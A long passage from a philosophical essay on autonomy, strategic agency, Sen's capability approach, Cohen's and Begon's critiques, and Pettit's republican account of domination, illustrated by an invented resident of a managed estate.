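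The examples are less decisive than Oshana suggests. Baumann doubts that people's intuitions about them agree, and Khader reports that feminist philosophers judge even ordinary cases differently. Some treat a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others treat the same person as a central example of its loss. Most real slaves would also fail Christman's test, because slaveholders kept them from education and punished dissent. The two theories disagree only about a slave whose capacity for reflection has survived intact, and it is hard to be sure whether someone so unusual is autonomous.

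### Whether relational accounts impose an ideal of life

Christman's main objection is about the role of autonomy in politics, where he argues the concept helps settle whose interests count as a matter of justice and who can take part in democratic decisions. Suppose a woman thinks carefully and commits herself to a religious community in which men make the important decisions. On Oshana's account she may not be autonomous, whatever her reasons. Christman concludes that relational accounts treat an egalitarian way of life as an ideal for everyone, including people who have considered and rejected it, a position philosophers call perfectionism.

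Oshana can reply that she places no limits on what people value. On her account, the released prisoner who misses his cell is still autonomous, and so is a wife who prizes obedience, as long as she could stop obeying. Christman's conditions are also less neutral than they appear, since few people could meet them in a community that punishes curiosity about other ways of life. Oshana also doubts that a kind of autonomy that slaves can have is valuable enough to help judge whether institutions are just.

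These are good replies to the charge that Oshana dictates people's values, but they do not fully answer Christman. Someone who wants to submit *irrevocably* cannot live as she wishes and remain autonomous on Oshana's account. Freyenhagen's *Autonomy's Substance* suggests a better standard, at least for liberal societies: whether reasonable people could accept the values that an account relies on. A requirement that people be able to leave a community would have a fair chance of meeting this standard, because even devoted members can accept it, but a requirement that all marriages be equal would be less likely to meet it.

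Khader has a different worry, that if oppression deprives people of autonomy by definition, they also lose the protection from paternalism that autonomy usually gives. She cites Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, and that income depends on their visible purity. Officials who closed the shrine for the women's own good would take away their living, and might not listen when the women objected.

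Relational theorists can avoid this result by basing the protection on something other than autonomy as they define it. If the women are competent adults, that is reason enough not to overrule them. It would be perverse to give someone even less power over her life because she already has too little. But this reply makes the limits on paternalism depend again on the inner capacities that Christman emphasised.

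### Three dimensions and two verdicts

Catriona Mackenzie proposes that autonomy has three dimensions, and that rival theories describe different ones. Self-determination, which Oshana's theory describes, is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions about one's life. Self-governance, which the theories of Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman describe, is having the skills and capacities to do so. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as having the authority to make such decisions.

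Another of Benson's examples shows why self-authorisation should be treated as a separate part of autonomy. An excitable, imaginative woman is married to a doctor who treats her passionate outbursts as a sign of mental instability. Because she trusts him and the medical science behind his view, she comes to believe she is incompetent. She can reason as well as ever, but no longer trusts herself to decide. Giving her more options would not help much while she feels this way.

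Mackenzie's scheme resolves part of the dispute, since Christman and Oshana can agree that the contented slave may have self-governance but lacks self-determination. They would still disagree about whether he is autonomous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Mackenzie's division leaves open whether each dimension is necessary. Baumann argues that philosophers cannot settle such questions by exchanging intuitions and should begin by saying what they need the concept for. Autonomy should not be too hard to attain if it is a status that protects most adults from interference, but it can reasonably be harder to attain if it is a standard for criticising societies.

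These accounts disagree about the original resident of the estate, whose letters nobody filters. She chooses her friends, books and working hours according to values she would not disown if she knew where they came from. Frankfurt and Christman would call her autonomous. Raz's answer would depend on whether her options are adequate when she has no say over where she lives or what work is available. Oshana would say she is not autonomous, because the managers can rehouse her and she cannot stop them. If a court-backed charter gave her enough control over her home and future, Oshana could immediately judge her autonomous, while Christman's view would stay the same.

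A landowner, by comparison, controls his home, work and money, but his childhood tutor secretly used hypnosis to give him his deepest convictions. He would repudiate them if he learned how he got them. On Christman's account the resident is autonomous and the landowner is not, so knowing that someone is autonomous tells us little about how much power they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy makes the same point when it warns that governing oneself does not guarantee a greater range of options in the future.

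A separate word for power is useful even though Oshana treats power as part of autonomy. If the tutor also left the landowner unable to examine his convictions, then neither he nor the resident is autonomous on Oshana's account, but calling them both non-autonomous leaves out what each of them lacks. The landowner needs to learn what the tutor did and recover the ability to think about it. The resident already knows her situation, and will remain in it until the managers give up some of their power.

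## Strategic agency, or power over the terms of one's own life

The landowner has strategic agency, or effective power over the main terms of his life, and the resident of the estate lacks it. "Strategic agency" is not a standard name for this power. Rational-choice theorists call people strategic when they choose in light of what others are likely to do, and even a prisoner scheming for a better bunk is strategic in that sense. Closer concepts in philosophy include Sen's agency freedom, the freedom to pursue whatever goals one has reason to value, and Rutger Claassen's navigational agency, the capacity to move among different social practices. In the working definition, the word "strategic" comes from feminist writing about development and the idea of planning from the philosophy of action.

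### From strategic interests to strategic choices

The sociologist Maxine Molyneux distinguished women's practical interests from their strategic ones in *Mobilization Without Emancipation?* (1985), a study of Nicaragua after the left-wing Sandinista movement took power. Practical interests arise from the conditions women already live in, given how their society divides work between the sexes. Water, health care and schooling for their children are typical examples, according to Panoramas' *Gender versus “the People”?*, and poor women are usually the most active in demanding them. Strategic interests are interests in ending women's subordination. Molyneux did not assume that women would recognise these interests or want to pursue them.

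Caroline Moser adapted the distinction for planners in *Gender planning in the third world* (1989), writing of practical and strategic gender *needs*. According to *Gender Needs*, a guide from the Philippine Department of Public Works and Highways, meeting practical needs may improve women's condition but will not alter their position. On the private estate, better food would improve the resident's condition, while a vote on the rules would alter her position. Many real projects address both kinds of need to some extent. A well meets a practical need, but it may also enable a girl to finish school if it saves her three hours a day of carrying water.

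Critics have asked who decides which interests are strategic. *Gender, Sexuality, and Politics*, a study based on interviews with 37 Nicaraguan activists, discusses an objection by the sociologists Ferree and Mueller that the distinction presupposes an outside judge. Kabeer's 1999 essay, which Staab and Razavi (2015) reprinted in *Gendered Dimensions of Development*, partly avoids the problem by focusing on choices instead of interests. A choice is strategic, or "first-order", if it has large consequences for how a person lives and helps to frame her lesser choices. Kabeer lists livelihood, where to live, whether and whom to marry, whether to have children and how many, who has rights over the children, freedom of movement, and friends. Someone still has to draw up the list, but agreeing that marriage matters more than what to eat for lunch is easier than agreeing on what women's real interests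 are.

Kabeer divides the ability to make such choices into resources, agency and achievements. Suppose a woman wants to leave her village for a job in town. Her resources include the bus fare, relatives who will take her in, and any claim she has on her family's future help. Agency, in Kabeer's narrower sense, is her ability to define this goal and act on it, whether by arguing, bargaining or slipping away at night. If she gets the job, that is her achievement.

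Achievements alone are poor evidence of power, because people can reach the same result in different ways. When Kabeer wrote, Bangladesh had a much higher share of women in parliament than Pakistan, but it reserved seats for women, and the ruling party nominated the women who filled them. Kabeer thought the sharp rise in the number of Bangladeshi women voting was probably a better sign of political progress.

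The working definition differs from Kabeer's account in two ways. She writes about empowerment, which only people who previously lacked the ability to choose can undergo, whereas someone can have strategic agency their whole life. She also excludes choices that infringe other people's basic rights or systematically devalue the person making them. That restriction makes sense for a movement deciding what to promote, but it would rule out saying that a tyrant has a great deal of power over his own life.

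### Planning and time

A single important choice is not enough for strategic agency. A woman might freely choose her husband in a society where, once they marry, he decides where they live, whether she works and whom she sees. She has made one of the most important decisions of her life, but she may not get to make another important one. The definition therefore includes the power to *revise* the terms of one's life and to influence one's later options.

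Using that power takes planning. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than the strongest desire at the moment. It is usually part of a larger plan, and most plans start out incomplete. Someone who decides in January to move to another city in September does not need to know yet which flat she will rent. The decision gives her problems to solve, such as finding work there, and rules out conflicting options, such as renewing her lease. She does not reopen the question every morning, though she may reconsider if her mother falls ill. Bratman thought people need plans because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

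Some things pursue goals but cannot plan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A person can also plan without having power. Bratman's account concerns how intentions work in a person's mind and conduct, and a prisoner serving a life sentence may have an elaborate plan for a farm he will never own. Power and planning also affect each other. If the managers of the estate change the rules every few weeks, the resident has little reason to plan for September.

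A person also has to understand her options. Kabeer borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "doxa" for customs that people take so much for granted that they never discuss them. Where no woman has ever lived alone, it may not occur to a young woman that she could, even if she has the money and no law forbids it. Kabeer therefore asks whether someone could at least have imagined choosing otherwise. This requirement seems right, but it should not be too strict, because nobody can imagine every possible life.

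Finally, the power must last long enough for a person to carry out plans and change them. If the managers let the resident run the estate on her birthday, she may make major decisions, but the managers can reverse them all the next morning. Political gains can be almost as insecure. The Sandinistas widened access to therapeutic abortion after the revolution, as *Gender, Sexuality, and Politics* recounts, and eliminated it decades later.

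### Choosing from a menu and having a say in it

The managers could offer the resident forty dishes instead of four, or ten kinds of work instead of two. The wider choice of work might make a real difference to her life. But the managers would still decide which options she had and on what terms, and they could take the new ones away. To have a say, she would need some influence over those decisions.

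Nicaraguan women experienced the difference after the revolution. The Sandinistas opened education, jobs and politics to them and established equality between the sexes in family law. But according to *Gender, Sexuality, and Politics*, the leadership tried to keep control of the agenda of AMNLAE, the movement's official organisation for women. It sidelined members who pressed for abortion rights by questioning their loyalty to the revolution. One activist recalled that it removed two heads of the organisation in succession over their alleged or actual relationships with women. AMNLAE still helped to bring about the family reforms, so women had a say in the options open to them, but the party would not let them use it on some subjects.

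Economists who study voting use "menu" in a more technical sense, for the outcomes that remain open to a person once we hold everyone else's preferences fixed. In a vote between two outcomes, a decisive voter has a menu of two, because she can bring about either. Any other voter has a menu of one. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) uses this to show that, when we know only the probabilities of other people's preferences,

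expected size of the menu = 1 + P(the voter is decisive).

Suppose a committee of three decides by majority whether to close the estate's clinic, and the resident has one seat and the managers two. If the managers always vote together, her vote never changes the result, so the size of her menu is 1 even though her ballot lists two options. If each manager tossed a coin instead, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to her, so the expected size would be 1.5. But even a voter who always decides the result has little strategic agency if somebody else chooses the questions and limits them to trivial matters, such as the colour of the carpets.

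Decisiveness is also too strict a test of whether someone had a say. Suppose the residents approve a charter by 70 votes to 30. Nobody was decisive, because no single vote changed the result. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) argues that it would be a mistake to conclude that no voter helped cause the result, and proposes a measure that also counts partial contributions. This matters for strategic agency because most people can change the rules they live under only together with others. Each of the 70 has a small share in the power to adopt the charter, though she has less control than if she could adopt it alone.

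### Luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry gave a 1980 article the title "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. Barry called the total success, so

success = luck + decisiveness.

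Luck in this sense need not be a coincidence. If the managers serve fish because they know the resident likes it, she is still lucky, because she gets what she wants without trying.

In an invented example, a kept person, such as the resident, has luck of 0.90 and decisiveness of 0.02, so her success is 0.92. A self-directing person has luck of 0.40 and decisiveness of 0.35, so her success is 0.75. The kept person gets what she wants more often, so anyone who cares only about that should choose to be kept. But only about 2% of her success depends on her own efforts, compared with about 47% for the self-directing person.

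Low decisiveness does not always mean low power, however. Someone who already has a 90% chance of getting what she wants cannot add more than 10 percentage points by trying. A popular chief executive whose colleagues agree with her about nearly everything could have exactly the same figures as the kept person. The difference between them appears only when other people turn against them:

| | Success now | Success if others turn hostile |
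|---|---|---|
| Kept person | 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Self-directing person | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 | 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 |
| Popular executive | 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 |

On Barry's definition, a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome, meaning the wider the range of other people's unfavourable preferences under which she would still be decisive. He therefore did not equate power with decisiveness in the present situation. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely with those of the United States than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

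Barry's idea captures much of what strategic agency adds to being well provided for. But it takes people's wants as given, so the resident's luck could rise to 1 if her preferences adapted to what she gets anyway. Lukes and Haglund object that other people's power may have shaped a person's wants, for example through censorship. Barry's measure also counts all wants equally unless we weight them, so someone who always gets her choice of breakfast but never her choice of home could score well.

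### Systematic luck

The political scientist Keith Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if the structure of society gives its members what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists. Governments that want to win the next election need a healthy economy, so they tend to protect business interests even if no business owner asks them to. Dowding thinks capitalists may also be powerful, and proposes testing this by looking at whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests, which a merely lucky group could not do.

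The residents of the estate could also be systematically lucky. Suppose the estate earns its money from their work, and healthy workers bring in more. Then the managers have an ongoing reason to provide good food and a good clinic, and every resident benefits without asking. If the estate switched to forestry and needed only a tenth of the workers, this reason would largely disappear, and the residents could do nothing about it.

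Lukes and Haglund argue that calling capitalists lucky hides their power and leaves it unexplained. Investors can put strangers out of work, or give them jobs, without intending to affect them. Not acting can also be an exercise of power, as when the United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They add that Scandinavian countries distribute income quite differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capitalists have depends partly on political choices.

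These are strong objections to Dowding's example. If politicians protect business because they know that investors might otherwise withdraw their money, investors can respond to a challenge and would pass his own test for power. But the objections do not show that the category is empty, because the estate's residents have nothing comparable to withdraw once the managers no longer need their work.

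Before the switch to forestry, though, the residents might have had more power than they used. If they had all stopped working at once, the managers might have granted them a charter, but each resident had reason to let others take the risk. Dowding attributes much powerlessness to such collective action problems, and he defended this view again in a 2021 reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*. He warns that a group can fail to act together even if nobody is stopping it. Lukes and Haglund reply that the powerful often help to create the problem. In the United States, they write, companies face only mild penalties for breaking laws that protect workers who try to unionize. Similarly, if the managers can evict the first resident who stops work, their power is part of the reason the others are cautious.

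### Three hard cases

A consumer may make hundreds of decisions a day about what to watch, eat, wear and buy, while her employer owns her home, sets her hours and can move her to another town. Like Raz's man in the pit, she has many trivial choices that give her little strategic agency. But small choices can add up to a large one. If she saves £3 a day, she will have £10,950 after ten years, which might pay for training and let her leave. Whether a choice is strategic depends on what follows from it, which is not always obvious at the time.

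A poor man with full legal rights has nothing left after paying for rent and food, so he can do little with his freedom to move to another city, enrol at a university or sue his landlord. His rights still have value, because he can vote or join a tenants' union now and could use the others at once if he inherited money. A rich woman whose family will not let her travel or choose a husband is constrained by their control rather than by a lack of money. Kabeer warns against treating women's lack of power as a matter of poverty, because prosperity can reduce inequality in food and health while tightening other restrictions on women.

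The third case is a powerful official who runs a ministry and could leave it tomorrow for another career, but whose teachers secretly implanted her deepest values in childhood. If the teachers are long dead, she has strategic agency but, on Christman's account, not autonomy, like the landowner with the hypnotist tutor. If they are alive and still adjust her values whenever they want a different decision, she lacks strategic agency too, because they control the terms of her life much as if they were giving her orders, and she could not revise those terms against their wishes. In an intermediate case, the teachers left her able to reconsider anything except her loyalty to the ministry, so she has power over most of her life but could never seriously think of resigning.

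The official's authority over other people is separate from power over the official's own life. Lukes and Haglund point out that a judge's own wants are supposed to be irrelevant when sentencing a defendant. A king who can start a war but has to marry the princess his council selects has enormous power over others and rather little over his own life.

### Whether anyone controls the terms of their life

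Someone could object that nobody has strategic agency. People do not choose their parents, native language or century, and a recession or an illness can wreck a careful plan. If even the landowner does not control the terms of his life, it may seem unfair to say that he has something the resident lacks.

Strategic agency comes in degrees and does not require complete control, so the objection fails. A doctor in a nearby town cannot prevent a recession any more than the resident can. But she can change employers, move, retrain and vote, and she has savings to live on while she does so. Chai and Railton recommend thinking about agency in general this way. They see no need for a canonical definition, and they describe agents by how developed each of several capacities is, such as planning and learning, instead of ranking them on one scale.

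We could similarly compare people by how many weighty matters they can influence, how much difference their efforts make, how far ahead they can plan and how secure their power is. Some comparisons will have no clear answer. A travelling labourer may be able to leave any job within a day but have little hope of a different occupation, while a tenured professor has great security but can work in only a few towns. Other comparisons are easy. If one person does at least as well as another in every respect and better in some, she has more strategic agency, and no weights are necessary. The court-backed charter would improve the resident's position in this way, because it would give her more power over her home, the rules and her chances of leaving without reducing her power over anything else. (Researchers have also proposed single-number measures, including one that expresses human power in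 bits.)

A harder version of the objection is that people's powers limit each other. If a hundred residents share control of the estate's rules, none of them can have as much control as a single manager had. Not everyone can have complete control, and in some matters even one person shouldn't have it. Kabeer lists whom to marry as a strategic choice, but nobody should be able to settle it alone. A woman who may propose to anyone and refuse anyone, and can afford to stay single, has as much power over whom she marries as she can have if others are to have the same power.

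## Capabilities, and whether being provided for counts as being free

The estate's managers provide the resident with food, medical care and a home, none of which she controls. Sen proposed the capability approach in 1979 as a way of comparing how well off people are. A long dispute about the approach concerns whether being provided for in this way makes someone freer or only better off.

### Functionings and capabilities

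A functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as being nourished or taking part in public life, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of someone who could walk, cycle or take the bus to work. All three are in her capability set, and if she takes the bus, that is the functioning she achieves.

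Sen thought income and possessions are poor measures of how people are doing. A bicycle gives no transport to someone without legs, even if it delights her, and someone with intestinal parasites needs more food than her neighbour to be equally well nourished. *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns 2017) cites a study of Chilean households in which income by itself did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition.

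Sen's best-known example shows why he cared about opportunities as well as results. Suppose two women each live on 600 calories a day and have lost the same amount of weight. One has a full larder but is on hunger strike, and the other has no food. They are equally undernourished, but only the hunger striker could eat. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, also takes the example to show that welfare isn't the only thing people have reason to pursue. The hunger striker is giving up some of her welfare for a political goal, and being able to do so is valuable to her.

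Now suppose that thieves empty her larder. She eats no less than she would have eaten otherwise, but she can no longer choose to end her fast. Standard consumer theory does not capture this loss. Sen explained in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that economists usually value the set of things a person can buy only by the best option in it, so someone who loses every option except the one she would have chosen counts as exactly as well off as before. Sen thought that having a choice could matter in itself. He also separated three easily confused questions: how much freedom a person has, how much it contributes to her well-being, and how much weight it should have when we judge a society or an action.

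In the same lecture, Sen treated public provision as a source of freedom. In 1984 South Africa's output per head was $2,340 and Sri Lanka's was $360, but life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka had introduced free or subsidised food in 1942 and greatly expanded its medical services in the 1940s, partly to fight malaria. Its death rate fell from 20.6 per thousand in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. The timing fits Sen's explanation, though figures from one country cannot separate the effect of the food from that of the medical services.

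Sen acknowledged that life expectancy measures an achievement and not a freedom, but he thought it was a good guide to freedom because nearly everyone who is offered a longer life takes it. That inference is reasonable for survival but not for most other goods. The resident's comfortable apartment doesn't show whether she could have lived anywhere else. Even with survival, freedom can grow in one respect and shrink in another. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose by about seven years between 1941 and 1951, compared with less than two in the previous decade. Sen attributed much of this to rationing and other public distribution of food, along with the new National Health Service. Rationing improved people's chances of a long life but limited their choice of food.

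### Well-being and agency, freedom and achievement

In his 1984 lectures, known as the Dewey Lectures, Sen combined the distinction between freedom and achievement with the one between well-being and agency, which gives four ways to assess a person's situation:

| | Freedom | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | The opportunity to live well oneself | How well one actually lives |
| **Agency** | The opportunity to advance one's goals, whatever they are | How far those goals come about |

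A person's agency freedom, well-being freedom, agency achievement and well-being achievement can move in different directions. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen described a doctor who is willing to sacrifice her own comfort to work in a very poor country but cannot afford to get there. When she comes into some money, her agency freedom rises because she can now pursue her goal, and her well-being freedom rises because she could also buy an easier life at home. If she goes, she achieves more as an agent but ends up with less well-being than before.

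A doctor may well find satisfaction in doing work she believes in, but it would be surprising if that satisfaction always made up for exhaustion, danger and fever. Sen's point requires only that it sometimes doesn't, so the point holds unless, as someone might argue, doing such work makes her better off whatever the conditions.

Agency in Sen's sense differs from control. He noted that if a person's goals include her country's independence or an end to famine, she succeeds in one sense when these things happen, even if she had no part in them. In a narrower sense, her success depends on her own efforts. If the resident hopes that the estate will open its clinic to the neighbouring villages, and the managers do so for their own reasons, she has an agency achievement in the broader sense without having done anything.

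Agency freedom also covers more than strategic agency does. A rich invalid might have great freedom to advance her goals, for example by funding a cure for a disease she does not have, even though her relatives decide where she lives and who may visit her.

### Nussbaum's list and Claassen's foundation for it

Sen deliberately left open which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum listed ten and thought every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species and nature; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason is the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on one's life plan. Control over one's environment has a political side, the ability to take part in the decisions that govern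 one's life, and a material side, which includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum did not use Sen's separate category of agency, because she thought the distinction between capability and functioning could serve the same purpose. We can describe Sen's doctor in Nussbaum's terms as someone who gives up some bodily health to live by her own plan. The scheme fits less well when a person's goal lies outside her own life. If someone wants a distant forest to outlast her and it does, she has achieved a good deal as an agent in Sen's sense, but it is hard to find an item on Nussbaum's list of capabilities under which her own life has improved.

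The resident can reflect on her life and plan her days, but she has no vote on the rules and no secure right to her home. She clearly falls short on both political and material control over her environment, which the list requires. Nussbaum did not allow a surplus of one capability to make up for too little of another, so a better clinic would do nothing to correct the injustice, however much it improved the resident's health.

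Sen objected to any fixed list that a theorist draws up without public discussion. He wanted the people concerned to discuss and decide what they have reason to value. Jansson reports that critics usually fault Nussbaum for élitism in telling people which of their values are right, and Sen for relying on a process in which a majority can reach terrible conclusions. Jansson adds that Sen's procedure is less neutral than it looks because it assumes that everyone ought to examine their values critically, when many people would rather rely on tradition or religious authority.

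The difference would matter if the residents of the estate discussed the question carefully and concluded that they were happy to leave the rules to the managers. Sen would have some reason to accept their verdict. Nussbaum could answer that they may ignore politics but should still have the vote, because her list is of capabilities, which nobody has to use. Her answer seems better, since the residents may change their minds, and some will have children who had no say in the decision.

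According to Jansson, Claassen called the selection of capabilities the "Achilles Heel" of the capability approach. In *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), he proposed selecting them by asking what people need to be agents of a particular kind. A person with *participational* agency can take part in the social practices she finds herself in, such as a trade, a marriage or a church. A person with *navigational* agency can also choose among practices and leave one for another. Claassen argues that justice entitles people to the capabilities they need for navigational agency. The orphan who knows only the monastery might be an excellent monk, and so participate fully, but lack navigational agency.

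This theory has the advantage of giving a reason for including each capability, whereas Nussbaum relied more on the hope that people from different cultures would agree. The resident's position is rather like the monk's, although she understands what she is missing. She can move among the jobs and friendships that the estate permits, but not beyond it. Still, the power she lacks is a direct say in the rules, which is not quite the same as navigation. Suppose a free bus ran to nine other estates, all willing to take her in, and all with managers who made every rule. She could navigate much better than before, and might even gain some influence if the managers were afraid of losing workers, but she would have no direct say in the rules anywhere.

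### Cohen's objection

The best-known criticism of the capability approach came from Cohen, who was sympathetic to it. Begon (2015) reconstructs his argument in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*. Cohen agreed with Sen that goods matter because of what they do for people, which includes more than giving them pleasure. We feed a baby to nourish it, which is different from making it happy. But the baby is nourished without exercising any ability, and adults get many benefits in the same way. A nutrient drip feeds an unconscious patient, sunlight improves people's health without their thinking about it, and people who live where there is no malaria escape the disease without doing anything.

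"Capability" is therefore the wrong name for what Sen had discovered, because it refers only to what people are able to do with goods. Cohen called the wider category midfare, because it lies midway between having goods and getting satisfaction from them. Midfare includes opportunities, results people achieve by their own efforts, and results that simply come to them. An account of welfare that leaves out the last group is, in his word, too "athletic". As Cohen (1994) wrote in *Amartya Sen’s Unequal World*, "there are many benefits I get which I do not literally succeed in getting".

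Suppose mosquitoes from a marsh on the estate spread malaria. The managers drain the marsh without asking anyone, and the resident never falls ill again. Any plausible theory of welfare should count this as a gain for her, even though she did not earn it, and Cohen's does.

Sen may never have held the view that Cohen attacked. Functionings include states of being as well as activities, and a person can be free of malaria without having brought it about. Sen could therefore count it as part of the resident's achieved well-being without changing his theory. Cohen's objection is stronger against the claim that she has gained a *freedom*. Sen complained in turn that midfare fails to distinguish the rich person who fasts from the poor person who starves, but Begon considers this uncharitable, because midfare includes opportunities and only the rich person has the opportunity to eat.

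### Sen's reply and the meaning of control

Sen answered that "athleticism was never intended" and that words like "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He thought active choice was an important part of living freely, but not all of it. People would choose to live without malaria if they could, so a government that eliminates it gives them more of the life they would choose, and in that respect makes them freer. Sen called this effective freedom. He argued that modern societies are too complicated to give each person full control over her own life, but that it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody in them is free.

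How plausible this is depends on why the person gets what she would have chosen. There are at least three possibilities in the case of the marsh:

- The managers drain it to build a golf course, and the end of malaria is a side effect.
- They drain it because they know that the residents want it drained, and would have left it alone otherwise.
- The residents vote to drain it, and the managers have to obey.

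In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen required whoever holds the levers to use them as the person would choose, and *because* she would choose it. That covers the second possibility but not the first. In a later remark that Begon quotes, he was less strict, and said that a person's freedom can grow when something she values happens even if she "had nothing to do with the occurrence". On that version the golf course makes the residents freer too, which is hard to believe. (Sen did not think that outcomes are all that matters, as his example of Natasha shows.)

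Cohen replied that even the second possibility falls short of real freedom, which he took to be genuine control over one's life. He distinguished two values in the successful use of freedom: that the world conforms to my will, and that I make it do so. Sometimes the second value hardly matters, and we can welcome the first without reservation, but we should not call it freedom when the second is missing. On the estate, then, draining the marsh makes the resident healthier but no freer, and she may have no reason to mind.

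The choice of word matters here, even though the two men agreed that the resident benefits and that she did not control the decision. The economist Frank Knight preferred to say that a poor man lacks "power" rather than freedom, and Sen remarked that the choice of term may not matter as long as we give the thing its due importance. But Sen also thought it unfair to define freedom narrowly while relying on the appeal of the word's broader sense. The same complaint applies to effective freedom, because much of the appeal of "freedom" comes from the idea of running one's own life. A report that the estate's residents are free because they get what they would have chosen would mislead most readers.

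The philosopher Serena Olsaretti tried to defend Sen in another way. In her view, a functioning improves a person's life only if she endorses it. People are more likely to endorse what they have freely chosen, and they choose more freely when they could also refuse. This gives governments a reason to offer opportunities instead of imposing results, without requiring people to control everything that happens to them. Begon objects that endorsement, as Olsaretti defines it, requires only that nobody has forced the functioning on the person, so brainwashing could produce it. If the managers who filtered the resident's letters were better at securing her endorsement than free choice was, the argument for free choice would fail.

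### Begon's separation of welfare from policy

Begon accepts Cohen's view that freedom requires control but denies that this is a reason to give up the capability approach. Cohen's examples show that control is not necessary for a benefit to raise someone's welfare. That leaves open whether governments should aim to give people control, and Begon thinks they should, because they owe their citizens respect as people who can decide for themselves. So the managers improved the resident's welfare when they drained the marsh, but a just government in their place would have asked her first.

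On Begon's account, a person can control an outcome without acting. She controls it if her considered and uncoerced preferences determine it, whatever they are, and if this does not depend on a more powerful person's favour. Even an unconscious patient can have control, provided that her doctors give her the treatment she prefers because she prefers it. The condition about favour comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and it leads Begon to disagree with Sen about a disabled woman who can leave her house only as long as volunteers are willing to help. The condition that preferences must determine the outcome whatever they are is also demanding, because it means that people have the capability for health only if they can choose to be unhealthy.

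The end of malaria is not a capability, because nobody in a region where the mosquitoes' breeding grounds have been drained can choose to live with the disease. Governments still have good reason to bring it about, because healthy people have more options. But ending malaria changes everyone's surroundings, and no resident could control the decision alone without taking control from the rest. Begon concludes that those affected should decide together, with each person's preference counting equally. She calls this power a collective capability.

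One vote among hundreds gives a person little influence over the result. Begon answers that the purpose of the vote is to treat people properly, not to get each of them what she wants. A resident who is outvoted has still had her judgement counted like everyone else's. When the managers act without asking, they disregard every resident's judgement, including that of residents who would have agreed.

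There are also limits to what a majority may decide. Begon compares two vaccines against serious but rarely fatal diseases, both of which work only if most people take them. The first has no side effects, and a majority may make it compulsory. The second leaves half of those who take it infertile, so a majority probably may not require it, because that would take away some people's control over a whole area of their lives. A group should decide only what necessarily affects the group. On the estate, all the residents should decide about the marsh, but whether one woman moves to another building is her own decision. The court-backed charter divides decisions in this way, which is close to what Begon recommends.

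In another example, Begon imagines a benevolent ruler who sets up a health service and then hands it over to an independent body that he cannot influence. His subjects no longer depend on his whims, but she thinks they still lack an important freedom because they had no control over whether the service was established. Taken literally, this standard is too demanding, since nearly everyone is born into institutions that earlier generations created. More plausibly, people need the power to change such a service once it exists. The ruler's subjects lack that power too if they, like him, cannot influence the independent body.

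Begon's position has drawbacks, which are clearest when delay is dangerous. If organising a vote on the marsh took a year, and 20 residents died of malaria in the meantime, most people would say the managers should have gone ahead without one. Begon does not try to persuade those who care little about autonomy, and her paper gives no rule for weighing respect against lives. Cohen's baby is also a problem for anyone who makes control the aim of policy, because a baby has no considered preferences. Nussbaum accepted that governments may aim directly at functionings for children, as they do when they make school compulsory, and Begon could say the same.

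Begon insists on control mainly to avoid paternalism, which raises a further difficulty. She counts an act as paternalistic only if it comes from distrust of people's ability to judge their own interests, so she thinks we can fund cancer research without being paternalistic towards future generations, who have no say in it. But then the managers who drained the marsh for a golf course were not being paternalistic either, though they consulted nobody. Begon's second argument covers this case. She argues that people cannot plan their lives around a benefit that might end when someone's goodwill does, and that they do not have equal standing if they must court that goodwill to keep the benefit.

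## Domination, or good treatment that depends on another's goodwill

Begon's worry about benefits that last only as long as someone's goodwill comes from Pettit, whose theory of freedom revives a tradition going back to the Roman republic. Roman republicans held that even a slave with a kindly master was unfree, because he lived under another person's power, which they called *dominatio*. Philosophers call this view republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that people who look back to this tradition often treat domination as the main complaint in politics.

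### Pettit's definition

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the choices open to the other.

To *interfere* is to make someone's choice worse, more or less intentionally. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) lists three ways to do this: removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about it. An offer the person can refuse is not interference, since it only adds an option.

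The capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Pettit's main example in later work is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do almost anything a woman of her time could do. As Qizilbash recounts in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, he bans only macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts. But he could restrict her whenever he liked, so Pettit says she is not free. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them.

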